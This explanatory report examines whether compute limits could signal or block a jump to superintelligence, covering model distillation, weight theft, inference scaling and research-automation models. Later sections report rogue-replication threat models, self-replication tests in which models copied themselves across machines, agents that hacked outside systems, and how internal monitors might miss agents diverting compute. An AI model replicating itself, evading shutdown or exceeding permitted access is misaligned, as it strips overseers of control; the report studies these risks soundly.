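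DeepSeek's most recent language model is V4.1-Flash-1017, released on 17 October 2026. In the company's own tests it scored 77 on a software engineering benchmark, against 74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek charges $0.59 to $1.19 per million tokens of output, as Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reports, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 5 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tamindir's *DeepSeek'in Yeni Modeli Bazı Testlerde Claude'u Geride Bıraktı* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 was ahead on six of the eleven tests in DeepSeek's table, including a set of very hard academic questions (56.3 against 42.6), and that nobody had independently checked the scores. OpenAI had begun rolling out the stronger GPT-6 Astra six weeks before DeepSeek's release.

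These results show that efficient methods can keep a developer with fewer chips within months of the leaders, but not that it could manage without large numbers of chips. DeepSeek probably had tens of thousands of chips by the time it released R1, and smuggled chips may make up a third of China's AI compute. Efficiency has also increased DeepSeek's need for hardware in one respect, because the low prices it allows attract users. In the week of the October release, DeepSeek's service went down for about five hours, and some experts blamed a shortage of computing resources, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

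The lag could also grow quickly during a jump. Followers have kept up while leading companies sold access to their best models and progress was steady. Half the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep a human-level system for their own research, which would leave rivals much less to copy. If the leader's progress sped up, a four-month lag would mean a far larger difference in ability.

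## Data limits and the covert copying of models

Premise 4 of the hardware argument concerns training data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that sometime between 2026 and 2032 the largest training runs will use about as much text as people have ever made public, if current trends continue. It puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. DeepSeek and Meta each used about 15 trillion tokens for the 2024 models compared earlier, or 5% of the central estimate.

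### How much text a jump would use

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers get the most from their compute by increasing model size and the amount of text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run on *T* tokens with *T*/20 parameters takes about 6 × (*T*/20) × *T* = 0.3*T*<sup>2</sup> FLOP. The amount of text needed grows only with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times as much text.

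By this rule, a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would need about 41 trillion tokens, and a run a hundred times larger would need about 410 trillion, more than the central estimate of the whole stock. The text would run out at about 54 times Grok 4's compute, or anywhere from six to 600 times across the range of estimates for the stock. Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, which uses no new text, so they would reach the limit at a somewhat higher total compute than the rule implies.

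Public text is also a poor source for some skills. Professionals publish little of their daily work, so the web holds many finished programs and papers but few records of the weeks of false starts behind them. Other data can't be scraped because it doesn't exist until someone runs a laboratory experiment, and only a company with customers learns how people react to its model's answers.

AI researchers experiment through test training runs, which require chips. A few companies hold the records of past runs, including the failures. A leading developer therefore has much of the data most useful for automating its own research, while a small outside project has almost none. Many researchers expect a leading developer to withdraw its best model from customers. Doing so would lose it their feedback on that model, though its own staff could still supply some.

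### Data that a developer can make

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it learned which moves to favour by playing against itself. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and beat the strongest existing program. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games, so the method replaced a need for data with a need for compute. This works because the rules of chess specify exactly which moves are legal and who has won, and few jobs have such rules.

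Reinforcement learning with automatic checking, the method behind R1, extends the idea beyond games. DeepSeek tested it with R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 that had no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. But its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added some edited examples when it trained R1. R1-Zero was built from V3's base model, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The experiment therefore showed that a developer can add reasoning skill without collecting more human reasoning, but not that it can do without human data.

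Where no program can check the answers, generated data can make a model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model repeatedly, each time on text from the previous version. Rare facts and phrases disappeared first, and by the ninth round a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the damage stays limited if developers add the generated text to the human text instead of replacing it. Developers have no reason to discard the human text, so the second experiment is closer to what they do.

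A model can generate large amounts of training text with little compute, but making that text worth learning from is difficult. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. A model with V3's design could write 300 trillion tokens, as much as the whole public stock of text, using 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, less than 5% of the compute used for Grok 4.

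Developers pay people for that. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and a program checks the result. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that hires people to write and label training data. A year of training environments at $1 billion would cost less than one month of Anthropic's rent for the Colossus cluster, which is $1.25 billion.

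Models have also started to do this work. The Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) used Anthropic's Claude to write training tasks, supply solutions and set up the tests, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An AI with human-level ability should do this better and faster than the people developers now hire. For the leading project, a shortage of data would then mostly be a shortage of compute, which leads back to premise 1. The likely exceptions are skills whose results are slow to appear or open to dispute, such as judging which line of research will produce results in a year.

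### Copying from another developer's model

A project that is behind can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, on a large scale and through fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to three companies. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses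 Alibaba*. Anthropic's September threat report named seven companies and gave much higher counts.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
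| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the exchanges. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers with Claude's responses without telling them and kept the results for training.

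These are one company's figures about its competitors, and they cover only the activity it noticed. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it has not published the account and network records they rest on. It also cites the campaigns in arguing for limits on chip sales to China. An exchange can be a single line or a long programming session, and nobody outside the companies knows how many were used for training.

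The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a similar accusation in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the copied data. That omission would not change V3's count of chip-hours, but the figure would also leave out the compute that American companies used to produce the copied answers.

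The agencies say DeepSeek copied a dozen models to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those three came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but copying them cannot explain the original release, which cast doubt on the need for chips.

### How the companies answer

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims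 against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the June accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

More independent doubts concern the claim by American officials that Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, rested on stolen work. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers in July pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. In a September advisory, the agencies said that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Both the researchers and the agencies could be right, since a company can copy another model's answers and also design a better model.

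In January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its data. It later told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to Just Security. On 30 September 2026, it traced a core part of another campaign to people linked to Moonshot. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the activity began on 1 July, rose to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and involved over 15,000 users in all. OpenAI says it had stopped the network by 28 July.

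In October The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their newest models. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, and nobody has published technical evidence. If the report is right, copying can be very fast, since DeepSeek released its model about six weeks after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. Anthropic also reported in February that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

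### How much copying is worth

Anthropic says its own experiments show significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that the gains spread beyond the subjects of the copied exchanges, because general reasoning helps with almost every task. A model trained on exchanges that contained little biology or hacking still became more useful for dangerous work in those fields. Anthropic did not publish the size of these gains, so outsiders cannot say how many months of work a campaign saves.

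If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 4,000 tokens of output, they contained about 600 billion tokens, which would have cost about $15 million at Claude Opus 5's price of $25 per million. The output was only 4% as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3, so distillation cannot replace the main body of training data. It supplies a small amount of unusually good data for the later stages, when a developer trains a general model to reason and carry out tasks.

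In its February account, Anthropic argued that extraction at this scale needs advanced chips. The figures support this only in part. One training pass over 600 billion tokens with a model like V3 would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or a little over two days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. The copier needs many more chips to build the model that will be trained on the data, but the most compute-intensive part of producing the data runs on the source company's hardware. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the practice as one of China's responses to a large and growing deficit in computing power, which seems to explain its appeal better.

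Distillation alone is unlikely to take a model far past its source, because a model trained only to imitate learns the source's mistakes along with its skills. A developer could get further by combining the strengths of several sources or by using copying as a first stage. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of skilled human players and then improved by playing against itself. A company could similarly copy a rival's reasoning and then train on automatically checked tasks, but that second stage takes compute, and the leader is doing the same work with more chips.

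### How long copying stays hidden

OpenAI needed about four weeks to stop the July campaign and disclosed it two months after that. Anthropic accused Alibaba within days of the end of the period its letter covered, but Anthropic's later count runs through July, so the copying apparently continued after the accusation. The source company sees the traffic and decides when to tell anyone else. Distillation can therefore stay secret from outsiders for months, though the source company usually finds out sooner.

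Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that new defences cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The same cut would reduce Alibaba's campaign to between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges, and the upper figure is close to the combined total for the three companies in the February account. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says the new system wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, so the company has little commercial reason to relax it.

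Better protection at one company also moves the copying elsewhere, because a copier needs only one good model with weak protection. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. IBTimes UK cites sources who say Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI.

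Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer keeps to itself. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. Nor could outsiders distil a human-level system kept for internal research. Distillation therefore brings more projects close to the starting point for a jump to superintelligence, but gives the leader none of the data it needs to go further.

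People have secretly collected other kinds of data too. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries without the owners' consent. Authors sued only in 2024, two to three years later, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The claim about secrecy is the weakest part of premise 4.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would not have to train the model. For a model like Grok 4, that would save about 100 days on 97,000 H100s, or roughly $470 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would also avoid the need for the experiments that led to the final run, which probably cost several times as much. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes in 8-bit form, which fits on a portable drive.

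Someone who stole a model's weights would not get the training data, the code or the records of failed experiments, so they might not be able to make the next model. They would also need hardware to run the stolen model, and more to train a successor. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would start from the same ability but then progress more slowly. Theft most weakens the claim that the need for hardware would give warning in practice, since a state that was far behind could catch up with the leader without a large purchase of chips for training.

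Some AI models have leaked but, as far as is known, no theft of a leading closed model has been publicly confirmed. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on public file-sharing networks. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. Outsiders learned of both leaks because the leakers published the files. A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the owner might not notice because the original files would still be in place, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

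In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024) judged that developers could not yet protect their weights against the most capable states' highest-priority operations, and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Theft matters more during a jump than before it, because the leader's weights become more valuable as the gap to everyone else's models widens. The leader can prevent others from distilling its best model by no longer selling access to it, but the weights could still be stolen from its servers.

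## Running many copies, and AI systems that obtain hardware themselves

Someone who stole a model's weights would still have to find chips to run it, but the developer already has its training cluster. Premise 1 depends on how many copies that cluster could run.

### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

The chips used to train a model can have enough calculating power to run many copies of it. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips processed 14.8 trillion tokens of training text in 57 days, or about 3 million tokens a second. Generating a token takes about a third as much calculation as training on one, so the same chips had enough calculating power to generate about 9 million tokens a second, or 45 tokens a second for each of 200,000 copies.

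No real system gets near that number, because memory runs out long before computing power does. A server has to hold the model's weights and, for each copy, a record of the text that copy is working on. The copies share one set of weights, so the first copy takes a huge amount of memory and each later one takes little.

To see the size of the saving, suppose a model with a trillion parameters runs on servers that each have eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each chip has 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. The other inputs are assumptions. The weights are in 8-bit form, each server keeps 136 GB free for intermediate results, and each copy works with 100,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel. The record of that text takes 70 kilobytes per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, which stores 576 two-byte numbers in each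 of its 61 layers.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte | 1,000 GB |
| Memory on one server | 8 chips × 192 GB | 1,536 GB |
| Memory left for copies | 1,536 − 1,000 − 136 | 400 GB |
| Memory for each copy | 100,000 tokens × 70 kilobytes | 7 GB |
| Copies on one server | 400 ÷ 7 | 57 |
| Copies on 10,000 chips | 1,250 servers × 57 | about 71,000 |

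The server reads 1,400 GB of weights and records from memory to produce the next token for all 57 copies. Each B200 reads 8,000 GB a second, so eight of them can produce about 45 tokens a second for each copy. Real servers are slower, because chips wait for one another and copies must also read new material. Dean treats ten words a second as the speed of human thought, so a copy writing 45 tokens a second would be three or four times as fast as a person.

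The result depends heavily on how much text each copy needs.

| Text per copy | Memory per copy | Copies on one server | Copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 1.4 GB | 285 | 356,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 7 GB | 57 | 71,000 |
| 500,000 tokens | 35 GB | 11 | 14,000 |

It also depends on DeepSeek's compression of the records, which SemiAnalysis thought cut their size by about 93%. Without that compression, each copy in the middle row would need about 100 GB, and 10,000 chips would run only 5,000 copies.

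Carmack's guess of about 128 human-level systems on thousands of GPUs looks very low compared with these figures, since three servers would hold that many copies. But he was guessing about a system that nobody had built, and a human-level AI may have far more than a trillion parameters.

### The research workforce, forecast and actual

Dean forecast that in 2027 a leading company would have 300,000 copies of its best model working on AI research in the first quarter, each writing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 in the last quarter, each writing 430. The copies would use only 6% of the company's compute. He assumed the model would have ten trillion parameters at the start of the year and two trillion at the end, and would run on a chip of the company's own design with about 90 times the memory of a B200.

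A company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. By Dean's arithmetic, a thousand of those chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If the company spread each instance of the model over ten chips and had it serve only ten copies, the same chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would be about 15 times smaller. That loss of output is worthwhile only for work that has to happen in order, such as a long proof in which each step depends on the last.

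Dean's numbers are large mainly because he expected the leading company to have so many chips. In the first quarter, he assigned the research copies hardware with the processing power of 400,000 H100s, which works out to less than one copy per H100e. The trillion-parameter example has nearly three copies per H100e, but with a smaller model and slower copies. Dean's forecast for the world's stock of chips has held up fairly well so far. He predicted 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch counted 15 million the following month. The 6% share is much less certain, and Dean calls his estimates of how companies will divide their compute a best guess.

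Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported Anthropic's figure that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) That is a tenth of Dean's figure for early 2027, but it covers only one platform, so Anthropic's total is presumably higher. Anthropic's agents are also less capable than the ones Dean forecast, which he expected to outperform human programmers from the first quarter. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

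The agents apparently needed few chips. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but if they resembled the example above, 30,000 agents would take about 4,200 B200s. The company rents more than 220,000 chips at the original Colossus alone. Ten times as many agents, which would match Dean's number of copies but not their speed, would fit in about a fifth of that site. The agents may need fewer chips than this, because they spend part of their time waiting for programs to run. Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion of their decisions in August, and if all came from the same platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds.

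So a leading developer would not need new hardware to run hundreds of thousands of copies as researchers. How much they would achieve depends on how far research needs chips for experiments. Dean projects that experiments will use 35% of the company's compute by the end of 2027.

### Thinking longer instead of training a bigger model

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 answer better when they write out more working first, so a developer can replace some training compute with inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that using ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten.

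This both weakens and supports the hardware argument. A developer can raise its model's ability without another training run, so it doesn't need a bigger cluster, and there is no construction site for outsiders to find. Rules that depend on training compute would also miss the change. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but a model's training compute stays the same however long the finished model thinks.

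But the developer pays for a training run once and for thinking time on every task. Ord points out that if a model needs a hundred times the compute at run time, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. In the example, 71,000 copies would become about 710. Anthropic's rent for Colossus works out to roughly $5,700 per chip per month. At that price, each of the 71,000 copies costs about $1.10 an hour, and a copy that needs a hundred times the compute would cost about $110 an hour.

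In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace, using a chart from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. On that chart, a human software engineer cost $120 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. Ord concluded that the hourly cost of the best agents was probably rising, and that AI might be able to do a job long before it could do it affordably. His estimates rest on only a few curves read off the chart, and he thought METR's prices for the OpenAI models might be several times too high.

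Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen from one frontier model to the next, measured at the task length where each model succeeds half the time. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the trend towards longer tasks. This is better evidence on the trend because it compares successive leading models directly, but it doesn't contradict Ord's simpler point that pushing any one model to its limit is expensive.

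Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch warns that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, and that models below a certain size probably can't be capable agents at all.

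At Epoch's rates, a hundredfold extra cost would take two to three years to disappear. In a six-month jump it would fall only two- or threefold, so the first human-level copies might stay scarce throughout. Efficiency could improve faster if the copies worked on it. A developer can also train a cheaper model on the expensive answers, and Ord thinks that repeating this could be a form of self-improvement. Even so, long thinking makes premise 1 somewhat stronger again, because a project that depends on it could make use of far more chips than it has.

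Those chips would be easier to hide than a training cluster because each server in the example works alone, and Ord notes that running models doesn't require large central sites. Dean allows 1.7 kilowatts for each B200, including its share of the building's power use, so 10,000 of them would draw about 17 megawatts. If they were spread evenly over a hundred buildings, each building would draw about 170 kilowatts, far below the size of site that Epoch's satellite survey concentrates on.

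### When the AI system is the buyer

An AI system acting without its developer's approval would have to get a model's weights, find chips to run the model on, and keep people from switching it off. In 2024, METR described this as a distinct threat called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown.

The hardware for a small population of AI copies is affordable. An eight-chip server costs about $45,000 a month at Anthropic's price and would run 57 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Each copy would have to earn about $1.10 an hour to cover its share of the rent, and a copy that earned $10 an hour could pay for nine copies. With an income of $1 million a month, the population could rent 22 servers and run about 1,250 copies.

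That would be a serious problem for the police, but it is a tiny amount of compute for a jump to superintelligence. Renting 100,000 chips, as many as Colossus had when it opened, would cost about $570 million a month, and few sellers have that many to rent. Copies that could earn that much would already be doing the work of a large company, and investigators could trace their customers and bank accounts. Cloud companies could also refuse to serve them once they knew about them.

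A better algorithm could let rogue AI systems get around the need for large amounts of hardware. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s could train a human-level system by a brain-like method, a population of rogue copies could afford the hardware many times over. But it would first have to find the method, and the copies doing research for a developer would be looking for it with far more chips.

### Tests of self-copying

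*RepliBench*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a set of 20 evaluations that test four abilities an AI system would need to spread on its own: getting hold of a model's weights, getting money or compute, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment with simulated banks and cloud companies.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 scored under 5% on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and that two models scored over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at the early steps, such as renting a suitable server through a cloud company's website, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. In the first round of tests, every model also failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use on new customers. AISI expected them to improve at this as image generation improved.

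An average success rate of 60% overstates what a system could do outside the laboratory, where it would have to complete every step in order, undetected. With four independent steps and a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* notes that AISI had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

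In an experiment designed to provoke self-copying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves. This is evidence that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common in ordinary use.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that combines the steps, in which models received a single instruction to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 attempts in which it did not refuse, or 81%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in 2 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of the attempts in which it did not refuse, but it refused more than half the time, and its success rate was 15% if refusals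 count as failures.

One open-weight model, small enough to run on a single older chip, matched GPT-5.4's rate of one third. The researchers started it on a machine in Canada, and it then copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further help. They stopped the experiment after the third copy, which was working and could have continued the chain.

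The conditions strongly favoured the models. Air and colleagues gave each target one easily found weakness and no defences, and chose machines that already had suitable AI chips. The American companies' models could not reach their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. A real system would have to find poorly defended servers with enough memory for the model it was trying to run, and the better the model, the fewer such servers there are. An owner who pays for eight B200s is also likely to notice someone else using them.

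The improvement over nine months is still the most important result. Meanwhile, companies have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version no longer lists that ability as a threshold for them. OpenAI has moved it to a category that does not delay a release.

### Agents that left their permitted systems

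In 2026 some agents accessed outside computers without permission. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI began publishing regular reports of unauthorised or unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six.

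A break-in gives agents hardware they can use only if they can stay on the machines and run copies there. It is unclear whether any agent in these incidents kept compute afterwards. The incidents do show that an agent can get past its developer's limits for a time. The laboratory tests could not establish this because the researchers had asked for the behaviour.

An AI system could get far more compute inside its developer's own data centres than it could by renting or breaking into other machines. It would have to use chips meant for other work, and chip sales, customs records and satellite pictures would not reveal this because no hardware would move. The safeguard is the developer's own monitoring. Anthropic said publicly in September that an automated monitor screens every action its agents take before they carry it out. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more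 than 20,000 over the month. According to Mint, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. If 300 of the 30,000 agents (1%) were secretly doing something else, finding them would depend on those two systems.

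## Models in which AI improves AI on a fixed stock of chips

A huge workforce of AI researchers would bring superintelligence closer only if it could improve AI without getting more chips. To study whether it could, economists have adapted their models of how research makes economies grow. In these models, researchers and compute together produce better AI methods, and better methods make the AI researchers more productive.

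Tom Davidson built an influential early model of AI improving AI in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his model, the effective compute behind the best AI system determines what share of the economy's cognitive work AI can do. As AI becomes more useful, investors pay for more chips and more research, and AI does a growing share of that research. Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. His median estimate was about three years.

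The stock of chips grows throughout that model, so it cannot show whether AI could make the jump without new chips. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson held hardware constant from the moment AI can do all of a developer's research, and looked at whether software progress would then speed up or slow down.

### Returns to research effort

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster and more capable ones, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later gains take more work. For example, a developer can remove duplicated web pages from its training data only once.

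Economists combine these two effects in a single number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. It measures how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles.

Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in step with software efficiency. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the total research done multiplies the workforce by about 2.8. The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes about 30% less time. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold and the next doubling takes about 40% longer. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes the same time. So if *r* is 1 or less, AI could take over all AI research without setting off the explosion that Good expected.

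Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. The group includes the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Eth, Davidson and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

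Compute could easily be a constraint, and Ho and Whitfill get a much lower value when they count it as an input alongside researchers. According to an automatically generated summary of their article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), software efficiency at leading companies was growing about threefold a year, research staff about 2.3-fold and research compute about 3.7-fold. Compute accounted for about two thirds of the research effort.

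On those figures, the combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so the returns to labour and compute together were just under 1. On a fixed stock of chips, only labour can grow. Labour accounts for a third of the effort, so *r* falls to about 0.3. Each doubling of total research would then take about 60% longer than the last, and progress would soon fade.

### The ceiling that experiments could set

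Researchers learn which methods work mainly by training models with them, and training takes chips. A very large AI workforce could therefore spend most of its time waiting for experiments to run. In a 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson puts this objection into a standard economic formula:

*Y* = [*aK*<sup>*p*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*p*</sup>]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 at present. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour.

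The exponent *p* determines how well labour and compute can replace each other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − *p*). If the elasticity is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1 (*p* is negative), a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on progress.

If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, *L*<sup>*p*</sup> shrinks towards zero because *p* is negative. The labour term disappears, and *Y* approaches a ceiling of *a*<sup>1/*p*</sup>. With *a* = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5<sup>−5</sup> = 32 for *p* = −0.2, and 0.5<sup>−2.5</sup> ≈ 5.7 for *p* = −0.4. In this model, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however clever, could make software improve at most 32 or 5.7 times as fast as it does now.

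| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if *p* = 0 | Pace if *p* = −0.2 | Pace if *p* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Researchers at Epoch AI based the value of −0.4 on a study of American manufacturing, with an estimated elasticity between labour and capital of 0.7. They argued that an elasticity this low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but said they knew of no good estimate for AI research. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of *p* for other activities range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

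The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight *a*. Davidson assumes 0.5, but Ho and Whitfill's figures give compute a share of about two thirds. With that weight, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 if *p* is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 if *p* is −0.4.

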